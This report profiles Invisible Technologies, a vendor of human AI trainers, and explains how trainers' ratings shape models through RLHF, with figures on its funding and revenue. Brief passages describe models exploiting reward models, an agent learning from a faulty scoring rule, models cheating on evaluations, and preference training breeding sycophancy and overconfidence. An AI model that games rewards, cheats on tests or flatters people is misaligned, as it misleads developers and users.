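# Invisible Technologies and the contracted human feedback behind frontier AI models

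## What is Invisible Technologies, and how did an outsourcing company come to train AI models?

Invisible Technologies is a US company that supplies AI developers with human trainers, the feedback data those trainers produce, and tests of how well a model performs. It also runs back-office operations and builds AI software for ordinary businesses. Francis Pedraza founded it in 2015 as a service for people who wanted to hand off office chores, and it first took on AI training for a model developer seven years later. Pedraza no longer runs the company. In January 2025, Invisible Technologies (2025) announced that Matthew Fitzpatrick, from the consultancy McKinsey, would become chief executive. Much of what outsiders know about the company's first decade comes from interviews with Pedraza.

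Knowing how developers build a chatbot helps explain what Invisible sells. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, which makes it fluent but not reliable or useful to talk to. In a later stage, called post-training, developers try to make the model helpful, accurate and safe. A central method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, or pick the better of two, and the developer trains the model towards the kind of answer people preferred. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all use RLHF, according to the AI Now Institute's *America Already Has an AI Underclass*.

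An AI trainer is paid to write, rate, correct or test a model's answers. Recruiting and managing hundreds of trainers is a burden, so developers buy much of the work from human data vendors, which sell trainers' labour and the data it produces. Invisible is one such vendor, and it competes with Scale AI, Surge and Turing. The level of skill vendors look for has risen quickly. Reuters' *If your AI seems smarter, it's thanks to smarter human trainers* reported in September 2024 that in the early years, low-paid workers told models whether a picture had a car or a carrot in it. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of the AI developer Cohere, told Reuters that undergraduates had been good enough a year before, and that Cohere now had physicians and accountants teaching its models. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reported that by November 2026 vendors such as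 Mercor were offering professionals $100 an hour or more.

### From a bot with assistants to an assembly line

Invisible was Pedraza's second company. His first, Everest, made an iPhone app for personal goals. Half a million people downloaded the app, but Everest never found a profitable business model and lost nearly $3 million of its backers' money. Pedraza told this story in the June 2024 podcast episode *How to Build & Implement Systems to Grow Your Business* to Diamandis (2024), a friendly interviewer who had advised Everest.

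Pedraza got the idea for Invisible from his own to-do list. He wanted to delegate more than 40 hours of work a week, so any assistant he hired would soon need an assistant too. He described his solution to the technology news site Vator when the company launched with $2.6 million of seed funding. Customers emailed, called or texted a bot, which passed each task to one of a crowd of human workers, whom Invisible called agents, and sent back the finished work. Agents booked flights, scheduled meetings, looked for sales leads and drew up lists of job candidates.

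The price started at $10 an hour, and some 200 companies were using the service. Pedraza argued that if an employee's time was worth $100 an hour, an employer who moved 16 hours of that employee's weekly work to the service would save $90 an hour, or about $75,000 a year. He said the supply of willing labour was nearly infinite because some 70 percent of the world earned less than $10 a day.

The first version did not work. Pedraza told Diamandis that clients were ready to pay, but Invisible could not do the work efficiently enough to meet the demand. In 2017 he relaunched the company around what he called a digital assembly line. Invisible breaks a client's process, such as handling an insurance claim, into small steps. Software does the steps it can, and by 2024 the company had connected about 300 outside tools to help. The system sends the remaining steps to qualified contractors who are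 on shift, and a quality check follows. Where it could, Invisible charged by result, such as per claim processed, rather than by the hour, so it kept the gain when it found a faster way to do the job.

Venture capitalists were unconvinced because they expected a services company to have low margins, be hard to expand and be easy to copy. They liked software companies, whose margins Pedraza put at about 92 percent. By early 2020, according to Forbes' *Control Freak* (2025), Invisible had lost four of its cofounders and had gone back to its few loyal angel investors for more money. At one stage, each member of the core team was living on about $1,000 a month.

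### The menus and the models

The food delivery firm DoorDash rescued the company. According to Forbes, DoorDash needed to sign up restaurants faster than Uber Eats and Grubhub in March 2020, but the pandemic had shut the outsourcing offices that normally typed in menus and prices. Invisible had no offices, so it could still do the work. Pedraza told Diamandis that the DoorDash contract dated from January 2020, so DoorDash may already have been a client when it asked for help in March.

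The job suited the assembly line because no single program could read every menu. One restaurant would send a photograph of a Korean menu, another a spreadsheet, and a third a link to a website. Invisible charged per menu. Pedraza said in a May 2025 interview on the podcast Pioneers of AI, *The start-up fixing AI's errors*, that the company later did similar work for Uber, Grubhub, Delivery Hero and others.

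OpenAI approached Invisible in early 2022, though Pedraza told Reuters it was that spring, some months before the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI's model hallucinated, stating false things as fluently as true ones, and users could persuade early versions to say that two plus two did not equal four. OpenAI wanted a partner to supply human feedback on a large scale.

As outsourcing, training language models resembled Invisible's earlier work copying menus. In both cases, the client had work that was too varied for software and too bulky for its own staff. Invisible could recruit people for it, divide it up, check it and charge by the unit, which was now a training conversation. The main difference was who did the work. Copying a menu takes no special training, but checking a model's answer about French Beaux-Arts art requires knowledge of the field, so Invisible began to hire people with master's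 degrees and doctorates.

A person familiar with OpenAI's processes told Reuters that the company's own researchers devised the experiments, such as ones to reduce hallucinations or improve writing style, and had dozens running at any time. Trainers from Invisible and other vendors then worked on them. So Invisible helped train the models behind ChatGPT, but so did its competitors, and there is no public measure of how much of the improvement came from Invisible's trainers.

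Hundreds of Invisible contractors were training OpenAI's models in early 2023, according to Business Insider's *An outsourcing firm cut dozens of contractors* (2023), and Invisible laid off 31 of them that year. The reporter obtained internal messages and a recording of a staff meeting, which makes the article the best evidence of the contract's size that does not rest on Pedraza's word. *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (Albergotti and Matsakis, 2023) reported that OpenAI had taken on roughly 1,000 remote contractors in half a year, a period that included the same months. That was OpenAI's total in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe, and the article did not mention Invisible. In September 2024, Pedraza told Reuters that more than 1,000 contract workers served OpenAI alone, at a time when he put Invisible's whole workforce at 5,000. OpenAI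 did not respond to requests for comment from Business Insider or Reuters.

Pedraza told Diamandis that Invisible's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) grew from about $1 million in January 2020 to $25 million two years after DoorDash's first year as a client, and then to $100 million at the end of 2023. Sacra's *Invisible* attributes the company's recent growth to RLHF contracts, with OpenAI's as the turning point.

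### Which developers confirm it

Pedraza told Reuters that, after OpenAI, Invisible became a training partner to most of the companies building generative AI, including Cohere, AI21 and Microsoft. Cohere and AI21, an Israeli developer of language models for businesses, confirmed to Reuters that they were clients, but Microsoft did not. Zhang said he had used Invisible's trainers to teach Cohere's model to find relevant information in a large set of data. AI21's co-chief executive, Ori Goshen, said in a joint announcement published by Invisible that AI21 had chosen the company for its ability to provide high-quality data at scale. Forbes also reported contracts with Microsoft and Amazon, but did not say whether either had confirmed them.

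It is less clear whether Invisible still works for OpenAI. In a company profile for a 2025 event, Invisible said it helped to train models for OpenAI, Apple, Microsoft and Cohere. By 2026 its website listed Microsoft, AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and Cohere. In May 2026 the description of a podcast episode with Fitzpatrick, AI and the Future of Work's *From AI Hype to Real Deployment* (2026), listed the same three.

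That omission does not show that the contract ended. The AI21 announcement, made under Fitzpatrick's predecessor, Ben Plummer, had already left OpenAI out of its standard paragraph about Invisible, which named Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere. Plummer was chief executive in 2024, when Pedraza was telling interviewers about the OpenAI work in the present tense. Companies stop naming a customer in their publicity for many reasons, including confidentiality clauses. The host of Diamandis's podcast, Moonshots (2025), introduced Fitzpatrick in December 2025 and said only that Invisible provided training for most of the large language model providers. Neither company appears to have publicly confirmed whether the OpenAI contract is still in force.

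### Pedraza's "sovereignty game"

After the venture capitalists turned him down, Pedraza made independence from them a principle. In what he calls the "venture game", a founder raises round after round, spends the money on growth, and sells the company or lists it on the stock market within five to eight years. By then the investors usually own most of it and control the board. In the "sovereignty game", the founder raises only enough to reach profit and plans for 20 years or more. The owners make money from dividends, or by selling shares to new investors or back to the company. Forbes reported that Pedraza was vocal about his intention never to sell Invisible or list it.

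He raised Invisible's early money in small amounts, some no more than $500,000. By his account, the company had raised only $7 million when it became profitable in 2021, with annualized revenue of $11 million and a yearly profit of $1 million.

Invisible made up for part of the missing capital by giving its core team, whom Pedraza calls partners, shares in return for low pay. Someone who had earned $200,000 elsewhere might join for $50,000 or $70,000 and a yearly grant of equity. Partners reviewed the company's accounts together every month and could question the strategy. Pedraza believes that owners look after a business better than salaried employees do, and that workers should hold most of the shares when their labour creates most of the value.

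The arrangement did not include the AI trainers, though. Pedraza described three layers to Diamandis: partners, who have equity; specialists, who help build the company and hope to become partners; and, below both, agents, the contractors who do the clients' work, including AI training. When he says that the team owns Invisible, he means about 300 people in a workforce of thousands.

He also believes AI will continue to need people. He told Pioneers of AI that a model without a person to check and correct it is "just talking to itself." His wider theory draws on Ronald Coase, the economist who explained the size of firms by the cost of finding, coordinating and switching between suppliers. If AI makes all of that cheaper, Pedraza reasons, companies will shrink and buy labour from networks such as Invisible when they need it. In 2024 he told Diamandis that outsourcing could grow from 10 percent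 of work to between 50 and 90 percent by the end of the century. Pedraza has a commercial interest in this forecast because he sells outsourced labour. The forecast is also in tension with his later remark to Pioneers of AI that companies with no people in them may be possible.

### Buying out the investors

Visionary Ventures, Invisible's venture arm, wrote, "There's only one way to fire your investors: buybacks." In a buyback, a company pays shareholders for their shares and either cancels them or gives them to someone else. Suppose investors and staff each hold 50 of a company's 100 shares, and the company buys 20 from the investors. If it cancels those shares, the staff own 50 of the remaining 80, or 62.5 percent. If it gives them to the staff, the staff own 70 percent. Pedraza's figures for Invisible resemble the second case: investors owned almost half, the company bought back about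 20 percent, and the team ended up with 70 percent.

The buying began in 2021, when Pedraza bought out investors he regarded as passive, at a price that valued the company at $50 million. According to Forbes, he was the only buyer and set the price. Over the three years to early 2025, he also borrowed $20 million to buy out early backers, first from Level Equity, a New York growth fund that charged as much as 20 percent interest, and later from JPMorgan. Invisible's *Company Summary*, an undated paper for investors written partway through the buyouts, reports $16 million of outstanding debt, $13.5 million of it owed to Level Equity, and about a fifth of the shares reclaimed.

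Interest of 20 percent is steep. Pedraza defended it by saying he expected the shares to rise tenfold, which would make the interest trivial. He was right about the 2021 purchase. Two percent of Invisible cost $1 million at the $50 million price, and the same stake was worth $10 million at the 2023 valuation of $500 million, before allowing for any new shares. (Reuters could not confirm the $500 million figure, which came from a private sale of shares.) Pedraza also argued that early investors, who had probably written their stakes down to nothing, got a clean exit.

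This defence is weakened by the fact that the investors who sold missed the tenfold rise. Pedraza acknowledged to Forbes that the incentive was to keep the valuation low, and he knew the company's prospects better than anyone he was buying from. Edward Lando, an angel investor who had invested at a $5 million valuation, told the magazine he often wished he had not sold part of his holding. Another former investor called Pedraza's long, philosophical business updates "intellectual masturbation." Forbes also questioned whether a company with limited funds should have spent them on growth instead.

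Published figures for who owned Invisible afterwards seem to conflict. In September 2024, Pedraza told Reuters that the team owned 70 percent and investors 30 percent. Forbes reported in its February/March 2025 issue that about 300 current and former staff owned 55 percent and Pedraza an estimated 10 percent. These figures are consistent if "the team" includes Pedraza and its share had fallen to 65 percent, the number he gave Pioneers of AI that May. He also said there that the company had raised $16 million in 2024, and issuing new shares would dilute every existing owner's stake. Forbes added that the staff's holding came to "around $1 billion apiece," which cannot be right. Fifty-five percent of the company's $500 million valuation is $275 million, or about $0.9 million each for 300 people.

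By then Pedraza had given up part of the doctrine. He told Pioneers of AI that Invisible had switched strategy and now needed outside capital to pay for research and strengthen its position against competitors. In September 2025 the company announced that it had raised $100 million (Invisible Technologies, 2025).

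## What do the trainers do, and how does their work change a model?

In early 2023 an Invisible contractor showed Business Insider how he trained OpenAI's models. He began his shift by opening his team's task list. One task was to have a conversation on any topic with the model while its web browsing was switched off. He typed a prompt, and the model produced four answers. For each answer he used a drop-down menu to mark the kinds of error he saw, such as false statements, bad grammar or harassment, and gave a rating from one to seven, where seven meant "basically perfect." He then wrote the ideal answer. The finished task went to OpenAI and to Invisible's quality checkers.

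Other trainers worked on the models' coding or creative writing, or on stopping them from saying certain things. Their most basic duty was to read conversations between the models and their users and flag messages that were illegal, private, offensive or full of errors. According to Reuters, OpenAI's Human Data Team, which designed the experiments, ran some with OpenAI's own tools and others with vendors' tools. The contractor's routine was therefore probably one of many.

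A finished task contains a prompt, four answers with their errors and ratings, and one ideal answer. OpenAI has not disclosed how it used the tasks it bought from Invisible, but in March 2022, around the time it approached the company, it published a method for training on this kind of material. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three stages. The model first learns to imitate answers that people wrote. A second model then learns which answers people prefer, and the first model learns to give answers that the second rates highly. Invisible's tasks could supply the human answers and ratings this method needs.

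### From a rating to a reward

The ideal answer can serve as a demonstration. The developer gives the model the prompt and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a higher probability to the words the trainer wrote. But demonstrations take a long time to write, and they don't show which of the model's own answers are bad.

The ratings can fill that gap if they are converted into preference comparisons. Four answers make six pairs, so if the trainer rates them 6, 4, 4 and 2, five pairs have a winner and one is a tie, which the developer can discard. Counting the trainer's own answer as better than all four would add four pairs. Comparisons are also more dependable than raw scores, because a strict trainer and a generous one may disagree about what deserves a five but still agree on which answer is better.

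The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, r. The gap between two answers' numbers gives the probability that a person would prefer one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the scores are equal, the probability that the trainer prefers A is 50 percent. If A scores one point higher than B, it is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 1/1.37, which is 73 percent. A gap of two points gives 88 percent. During training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the trainer's choice. With a one-point gap in A's favour, the penalty is 0.31 if the trainer chose A and 1.31 if the trainer chose B. Reducing the total penalty over many comparisons makes the scores better match the trainers' choices. Adding ten to every score would change none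 of the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between scores.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No trainer needs to read these answers, so a limited number of human judgments can shape the model's behaviour on far more prompts than people could review.

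The danger is that the reward model only approximates the trainers. A language model that pursues the score hard enough will drift towards strange answers that score well and that no trainer would have liked. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

adjusted reward = r − β × ln(new probability of the answer / starting probability)

The developer chooses β, which sets how strict the penalty is. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.1 × ln(10), or 0.23 points. The penalty therefore discourages large changes in behaviour that improve the score only slightly.

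### What 40 labelers did for GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI, not through Invisible. The contractors, called labelers, helped build a set of about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and another of 33,000 prompts with ranked answers. They ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine produces 36 pairwise comparisons.

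Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where a model should use only the text it is given, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of its answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias. The reinforcement learning took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3, which helps explain why developers soon wanted to buy human feedback in bulk.

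The labelers agreed with one another only 72.6 percent of the time. The researchers hired a separate group of labelers, who had produced no training data, to test whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of the 40 people who trained it. The new group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original labelers. Both groups came from the same suppliers, however, so this test doesn't show whether people other than paid labelers would share the preference.

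One of InstructGPT's faults also shows how a developer's instructions to labelers can affect a model's behaviour. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions had caused this tendency to hedge. They had told labelers to reward humility in the model's answers, so the labelers may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model would then have learned to score those answers highly.

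### Whose judgment enters the model

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular set of labelers, who were doing a paid job under OpenAI's instructions. The developer writes the instructions, the trainer decides what they mean in a given case, and the vendor checks the result. Because of cost, most comparisons in the InstructGPT data were each judged by only one labeler, so the data would usually not show whether another labeler would have disagreed.

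*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues at Apple, 2026) examines the reasons behind such disagreements. The researchers used 350 chatbot conversations in which 123 people had each judged whether the model's response was safe. For each person, they fitted a short set of rules to predict that person's labels, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the model changes the subject." They then compared these rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

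Some raters misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the model had responded safely. Other disagreements arose because the instructions did not specify whether a model may change the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts considered this safe, but some raters did not. Ratings also differed between groups. In one conversation, when a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the model praised the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find the response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

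Developers usually settle such disputes by majority vote, which treats careless mistakes the same as real differences in values. Better training can help raters who misread the task, and a clearer policy can cover cases the current one misses, but someone must still decide whose view of the flat-Earth conversation should count. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim a causal link between a rater's age and values, and 350 conversations are a small sample for generalising about generations. Their evidence better supports the narrower point that a vote hides why raters disagree.

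A vendor's quality check can help catch mistakes. In *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation*, Peters, Hashemi and Rae trained a model to predict which search-result ratings were wrong, partly from how the raters behaved during the task. Its predictions were only moderately accurate, but starting with the ratings at highest predicted risk of error made auditing 40 percent more efficient for a music-streaming service. This works when the checker knows the right answer. When the instructions are ambiguous, a checker who marks a trainer wrong may only be replacing one interpretation with another.

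Agreement among trainers does not guarantee quality either, because they can share a bias. Tom Hosking and two colleagues at Cohere found that an answer's assertiveness and complexity can skew people's ratings (Hosking, 2024, *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*). If trainers choose the more confident of two equally accurate answers 60 percent of the time, then by its formula, the reward model learns to score the confident answer about 0.4 points higher. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model sound more confident whether or not it is right. A preference for flattery would be reinforced in the same way.

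Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT users' prompts, sometimes with whole conversations. A contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several possible replies. The documents show that contractors are training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. Under one guide, replies should also be "appropriately warm", so each contractor has to decide when warmth becomes flattery.

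The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI filters the conversations to remove personal information but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Some tasks include a summary of what the user has asked ChatGPT before and where the user may live. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably do not imagine a contractor reading them. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

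### Simulated offices and expert graders

Much of the newer work concerns agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or a database to carry out a task in several steps. Rating a single reply is a poor way to teach an agent, since a mistake in the third step may do no visible harm until the tenth. Invisible Technologies now sells reinforcement learning (RL) environments, simulated workplaces in which a model can try a task repeatedly and receive a score. *Senses, teams, and twins*, the company's 2026 report for business customers, describes environments built from old support tickets, imitation software and invented customers. Experts in the field help decide what counts as a bad outcome.

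An accountant helping to train an agent that handles refunds might specify that it earns a point for sending the right amount to the right customer and loses one for approving a refund that company policy forbids. The agent can then practise thousands of times without the accountant watching. The accountant's judgment now goes into the scoring rule instead of each answer. A mistake there does much more harm, because an agent that earns a point for a wrong refund will learn to issue wrong refunds.

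In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) report that test tasks written by experts often contain unstated assumptions, incomplete descriptions of the environment and fragile grading code. Human annotators cannot reliably catch these faults, so the researchers built an AI system to look for them.

Rubrics make similar use of an expert's time, since an expert writes a list of criteria once and an AI grader can apply it to any number of answers. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, used a rubric to look for models that had cheated on its evaluations. It had too many transcripts for people to read, so it gave AI reviewers a list of known ways to cheat.

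Invisible also sells red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful or forbidden behaviour so that the developer can correct it. Invisible's software lets customers assign work to human annotators or AI agents. The company's *Data labeling at the speed of thought* describes a trial for an unnamed AI developer in which Invisible built the software for a set of coding tasks in 14 hours, found more than 50 trainers and delivered the data within four days of the first call. The same page claims that Invisible has trained more than 80 percent of the world's top AI models, but it doesn't list the models or define "trained."

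### Command A

Cohere has published more than OpenAI about how it uses human feedback. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes how the company trained a model for businesses. Cohere generated prompts automatically and produced two answers to each. Annotators rated both, and if one was better but still short of the top rating, they improved it. Cohere used the improved answers as demonstrations, and it used the ratings as preference comparisons for both Command A and its reward model. This is close to the routine that the Invisible contractor demonstrated in 2023.

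Invisible's role is clearest in testing. Cohere wanted people to compare Command A with its competitors without knowing which model had written which answer. Invisible says in *Cohere outperforms competitors in agentic enterprise tasks with Invisible evaluations* that the annotators were its own and included specialists in mathematics, databases, human resources and aviation. Wojciech Galuba, Cohere's director of data and evaluations, says there that Invisible had earlier helped reduce hallucinations in another Cohere model, Command R.

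The test used about 800 prompts, most of them written from scratch so that no competing model could have been trained on them. An annotator saw one prompt and two answers in random order, scored each answer from one to five, and said which was better and by how much. About 65 annotators took part in a typical comparison. Cohere counted a tie as half a win, so a 50 percent win rate means the two models were level.

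| Command A's win rate against | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.5 Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts | 68.8% | 61.6% | 50.4% | 49.0% | 47.2% |
| Reasoning prompts | 71.7% | 64.0% | 51.4% | 49.3% | 30.7% |
| Code prompts | 63.4% | 61.6% | 46.8% | 54.7% | 38.3% |

Command A clearly beat the two Llama models, roughly matched GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, and lost to GPT-4.5 Preview. All of these models are now well behind the best. On its page, Invisible claims that Command A "matches or outperforms its larger competitors", which omits the loss to GPT-4.5 Preview. Invisible also advertises an average win rate of 51.7 percent. No win rate in Cohere's table matches that number, but it is Command A's score on TauBench, an automated test of agents, so someone may have copied it from the wrong place.

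The annotators also compared GPT-4o with a version of Command A from before Cohere's final round of training on human preferences. That round raised Command A's win rate from 43.2 to 50.4 percent on general prompts and from 30.0 to 46.8 percent on code. These gains are good evidence that preference training produces answers people prefer, but weaker evidence that the answers are more correct. If the people who judge answers in training and in the test both favor confident prose, the model would learn to write that way and win more often, even if its answers were no more correct.

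None of these results isolates Invisible's contribution to the training, because Cohere had its own annotators and also bought from other vendors. Appen's *How Cohere Scaled Preference-Based Fine-Tuning for Enterprise LLMs* describes a 12-week project in which 200 Appen contributors did more than 2,400 hours of work for Cohere.

### How long developers will need people

Matthew Fitzpatrick, Invisible's chief executive, wrote in *Senses, teams, and twins* that AI will need human intelligence "in the loop for another decade." His company sells that human intelligence, so the forecast also promotes its business. The alternatives to human feedback are synthetic data (generated by a model), AI feedback (one model judging another), and rewards based on a program's automatic checks.

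Invisible argues in its report that a model trained on another model's output becomes a knock-off with the original's limits and blind spots. This is a reasonable objection to plain copying, but it is weaker when a program can check the answers. The model can then make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass, including solutions the original would not have found.

Cohere relied on people for some kinds of training data and on synthetic data for others. In mathematics, synthetic data worked better than human-written data, and Cohere relied on it heavily. For code, Cohere ran each program against at least four tests and set the reward to the share of tests passed, or −1 if the answer contained no valid code. But newly invented synthetic coding problems helped only its small models. The largest still needed human annotation, along with variations on existing data. For very long documents,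 Cohere generated the training examples automatically because human annotation was too complex. Safety data came more often from people.

Even where people remain, they may do less of the work. Cohere trained its reward model first on about 4 million lower-quality examples that other reward models had labelled, and then on about 350,000 better ones based partly on human preferences. Invisible predicts in its own report that trainers will increasingly correct first drafts written by models instead of writing whole examples themselves. Fitzpatrick could therefore be right that developers will need people for another decade, even if each model requires far fewer hours of their time.

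When AI models judge answers in place of people, the verdict still depends on which model is used and how it defines its terms. When Oesterling and colleagues asked five language models to label the same answers as safe or unsafe, each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of them. Researchers at Caltech warn that an AI judge may apply its own definition of a term such as "toxicity" with complete confidence and reward answers that fit its assumptions rather than the developer's.

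Human labels are also an imperfect standard for checking AI judges. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues had three trained people and five AI systems categorise 2,560 messages from teachers, then asked an expert to compare the results without knowing who or what had produced them. They concluded that treating the human labels as the standard can fail in ways that measures of agreement do not detect. Cohere, which tests safety mainly with AI judges because they are faster and cheaper, still checks them against answers that three specialists have each labelled by hand. On the harder task of deciding which of two answers was safer, its panel of AI judges agreed with people 77.7 percent of the time.

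## How does Invisible make money, and who runs it now?

AI developers pay Invisible to run projects for them. A developer might ask for 2,000 hard physics questions within a month, each with a worked answer and a rubric. Invisible finds and tests the physicists, assigns the questions, checks the finished work and bills the developer.

Clients usually pay for output rather than time, according to Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies. An AI developer may pay a set rate per 1,000 annotations, while a business that hands over its customer onboarding pays a monthly fee. With a set rate, Invisible bears the risk that the work takes longer than expected. If it prices a physics question at two hours and the physicist needs three, the pay for the extra hour comes out of Invisible's share.

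### From the hourly charge to the profit

In *Invisible vs Mercor*, another Sacra analysis, Asplund estimates that Invisible charges developers $30 to $45 for an hour of a trainer's work and pays the trainer $15 to $20. Invisible therefore keeps 50 percent of the fee at the bottom of both ranges and 56 percent at the top. It would keep only a third if it paid a trainer $20 an hour on a project billed at $30.

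Sacra estimates that Invisible's 2024 EBITDA, its profit before interest, tax and the gradual write-off of assets, was about $15 million, or 11 percent of its $134 million in revenue. If all of that revenue had carried a 50 percent margin, $67 million would have remained after paying trainers, and about $52 million of that would have gone to recruiters, project managers, quality checks, software, sales and other costs. EBITDA leaves out interest, which matters because Invisible has borrowed at up to 20 percent. At that rate, the $13.5 million it once owed Level Equity would cost $2.7 million a year.

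Sacra's estimate of Invisible's margin looks high compared with the margin of its rival Mercor. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of leaked documents obtained by the news site The Information, reported that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Mercor's gross margin was 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Invisible may keep more because it does more of the managing, or Sacra's estimate may be too generous.

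The move to more expensive experts could also shrink the percentage margin. A vendor that adds $15 to a $15 hourly wage has a margin of 50 percent, but one that adds $25 to a $100 wage has a margin of 20 percent, even though it earns more per hour.

### How large is the company?

Invisible Technologies reported revenue of $134 million for 2024, and Sacra estimates $60 million for 2023. Revenue grew more than 48-fold between 2020 and 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data provider Invisible raises $100M at $2B+ valuation* (2025). That growth implies revenue of a little under $3 million in 2020.

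Pedraza's claim of $100 million in annualized revenue at the end of 2023 is consistent with Sacra's figure, because a company that grows quickly can take in $60 million over a year and finish it at a pace of $100 million.

The newest figure is also annualized. 20VC's *Matt Fitzpatrick* (2025), the page for a podcast interview published on December 31, 2025, credits the chief executive with reaching $200 million in "ARR." ARR usually means annual recurring revenue, the income a software company expects from subscriptions, but training projects end, so it is safer to read the figure as annualized revenue. It is 49 percent above the total for 2024. Companies usually announce such milestones while revenue is still rising, so revenue for all of 2025 was probably below $200 million. Growth had therefore slowed sharply from 2024, when revenue more than doubled. Invisible does not appear to have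 announced a newer total.

Vendors are also hard to compare because they can book revenue differently. Suppose a developer pays $1 million for a project and the vendor passes $670,000 of it to the trainers. If the vendor books the whole bill, it reports revenue of $1 million and a gross margin of 33 percent. If it books only its fee, it reports revenue of $330,000. The vendor has the same cash left either way, but an investor who pays ten times revenue would value the project at $10 million in the first case and $3.3 million in the second.

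Under US accounting rules, a vendor books the client's whole bill as revenue if it controls the work before the client receives it, and only its own share if it merely arranges for someone else to do the work. A managed service such as Invisible's has a good case for booking the whole bill, though the company has not said publicly which method it uses. If its $134 million is the whole bill, its own share would be between $67 million and $75 million at Sacra's margins. 20VC listed this accounting question among the topics of its interview with Fitzpatrick and of *Mercor CEO on Why Application Layer Companies Have No Defensibility* (2026).

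### The 2025 round

Vanara Capital, an investment firm started by former employees of the private equity firm TPG, led Invisible's $100 million round in September 2025. It was Vanara's first announced deal. Bloomberg's *Scale AI Rival Invisible Technologies Valued at Over $2 Billion* (2025) attributed the valuation to unnamed people familiar with the deal, and Invisible's announcement did not give one.

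The price was about four times the company's $500 million valuation in early 2024. Part of the rise came from annual revenue, which in 2024 was 2.2 times its 2023 level. The rest came from investors' willingness to pay about $15 for each dollar of revenue, up from about $8.

Published totals for the money Invisible has raised disagree. Invisible Technologies counts $144 million including this round, which leaves $44 million from earlier years. Simplify's job-site profile, *Invisible Technologies AI*, gives $107.9 million, which leaves about $8 million. Pedraza said he had raised $7 million by 2021 and that another $16 million came in during 2024, which together make $23 million. Simplify has probably missed the 2024 money, since the $8 million is close to what he had raised by 2021.

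The other $21 million may be debt. Pedraza borrowed $20 million to buy out early backers, and companies sometimes count loans as capital raised. The amounts roughly match, but Invisible has not published a breakdown to confirm this.

Pedraza had built his philosophy on avoiding funding rounds like this one. In *Invisible Technologies raises $100M to make AI work in the enterprise*, Fitzpatrick (2025) wrote that the company had been profitable for half a decade and raised the money to "accelerate our mission." In the same announcement, Pedraza praised the years of building "quietly and profitably" and did not mention his earlier objections.

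At a valuation of $2 billion or more, the investors' $100 million buys at most 5 percent of the company. They have more weight on the board, where Vanara's managing partner, Hayden Lekacz, took a seat. Three of the six directors named in the announcement, including Lekacz, were partners at investment firms.

### Fitzpatrick, Plummer and Pedraza

Before he joined Invisible, Fitzpatrick ran QuantumBlack Labs, the part of McKinsey that develops AI software, and oversaw 1,000 engineers and product leaders. He hired Kit Colbert, a former chief technology officer of the software company VMware, to run the technology behind Invisible's platform, and doubled the engineering staff during 2025. By September of that year the company had about 350 staff, not counting contractors, and offices in New York, San Francisco, Washington and London.

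Sources conflict over who was chief executive just before him. Invisible's announcement of his appointment says he succeeded "outgoing CEO Benjamin Plummer." This is the most credible account, and it matches the earlier AI21 announcement, which came out under Plummer. Sacra's profile still lists Pedraza as chief executive, but the same page describes the September 2025 round, so that entry is out of date. Wikipedia's *Draft:Invisible Technologies* says Pedraza held the post until 2023, so Plummer could have followed him, but the draft is weak evidence because its author disclosed being paid for the work and Wikipedia's volunteers declined to publish it.

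Pedraza remains on the board. Invisible called him executive chairman in January 2025 and chairman in September. The change may mean that he had withdrawn from daily management, but the company did not comment on it.

### Selling AI to ordinary businesses

Fitzpatrick told Moonshots that Invisible has two sides. One, called Meridial, supplies the people who train language models. The other builds AI applications for businesses. Most of his public statements are about the second. Invisible has not published how much revenue comes from each.

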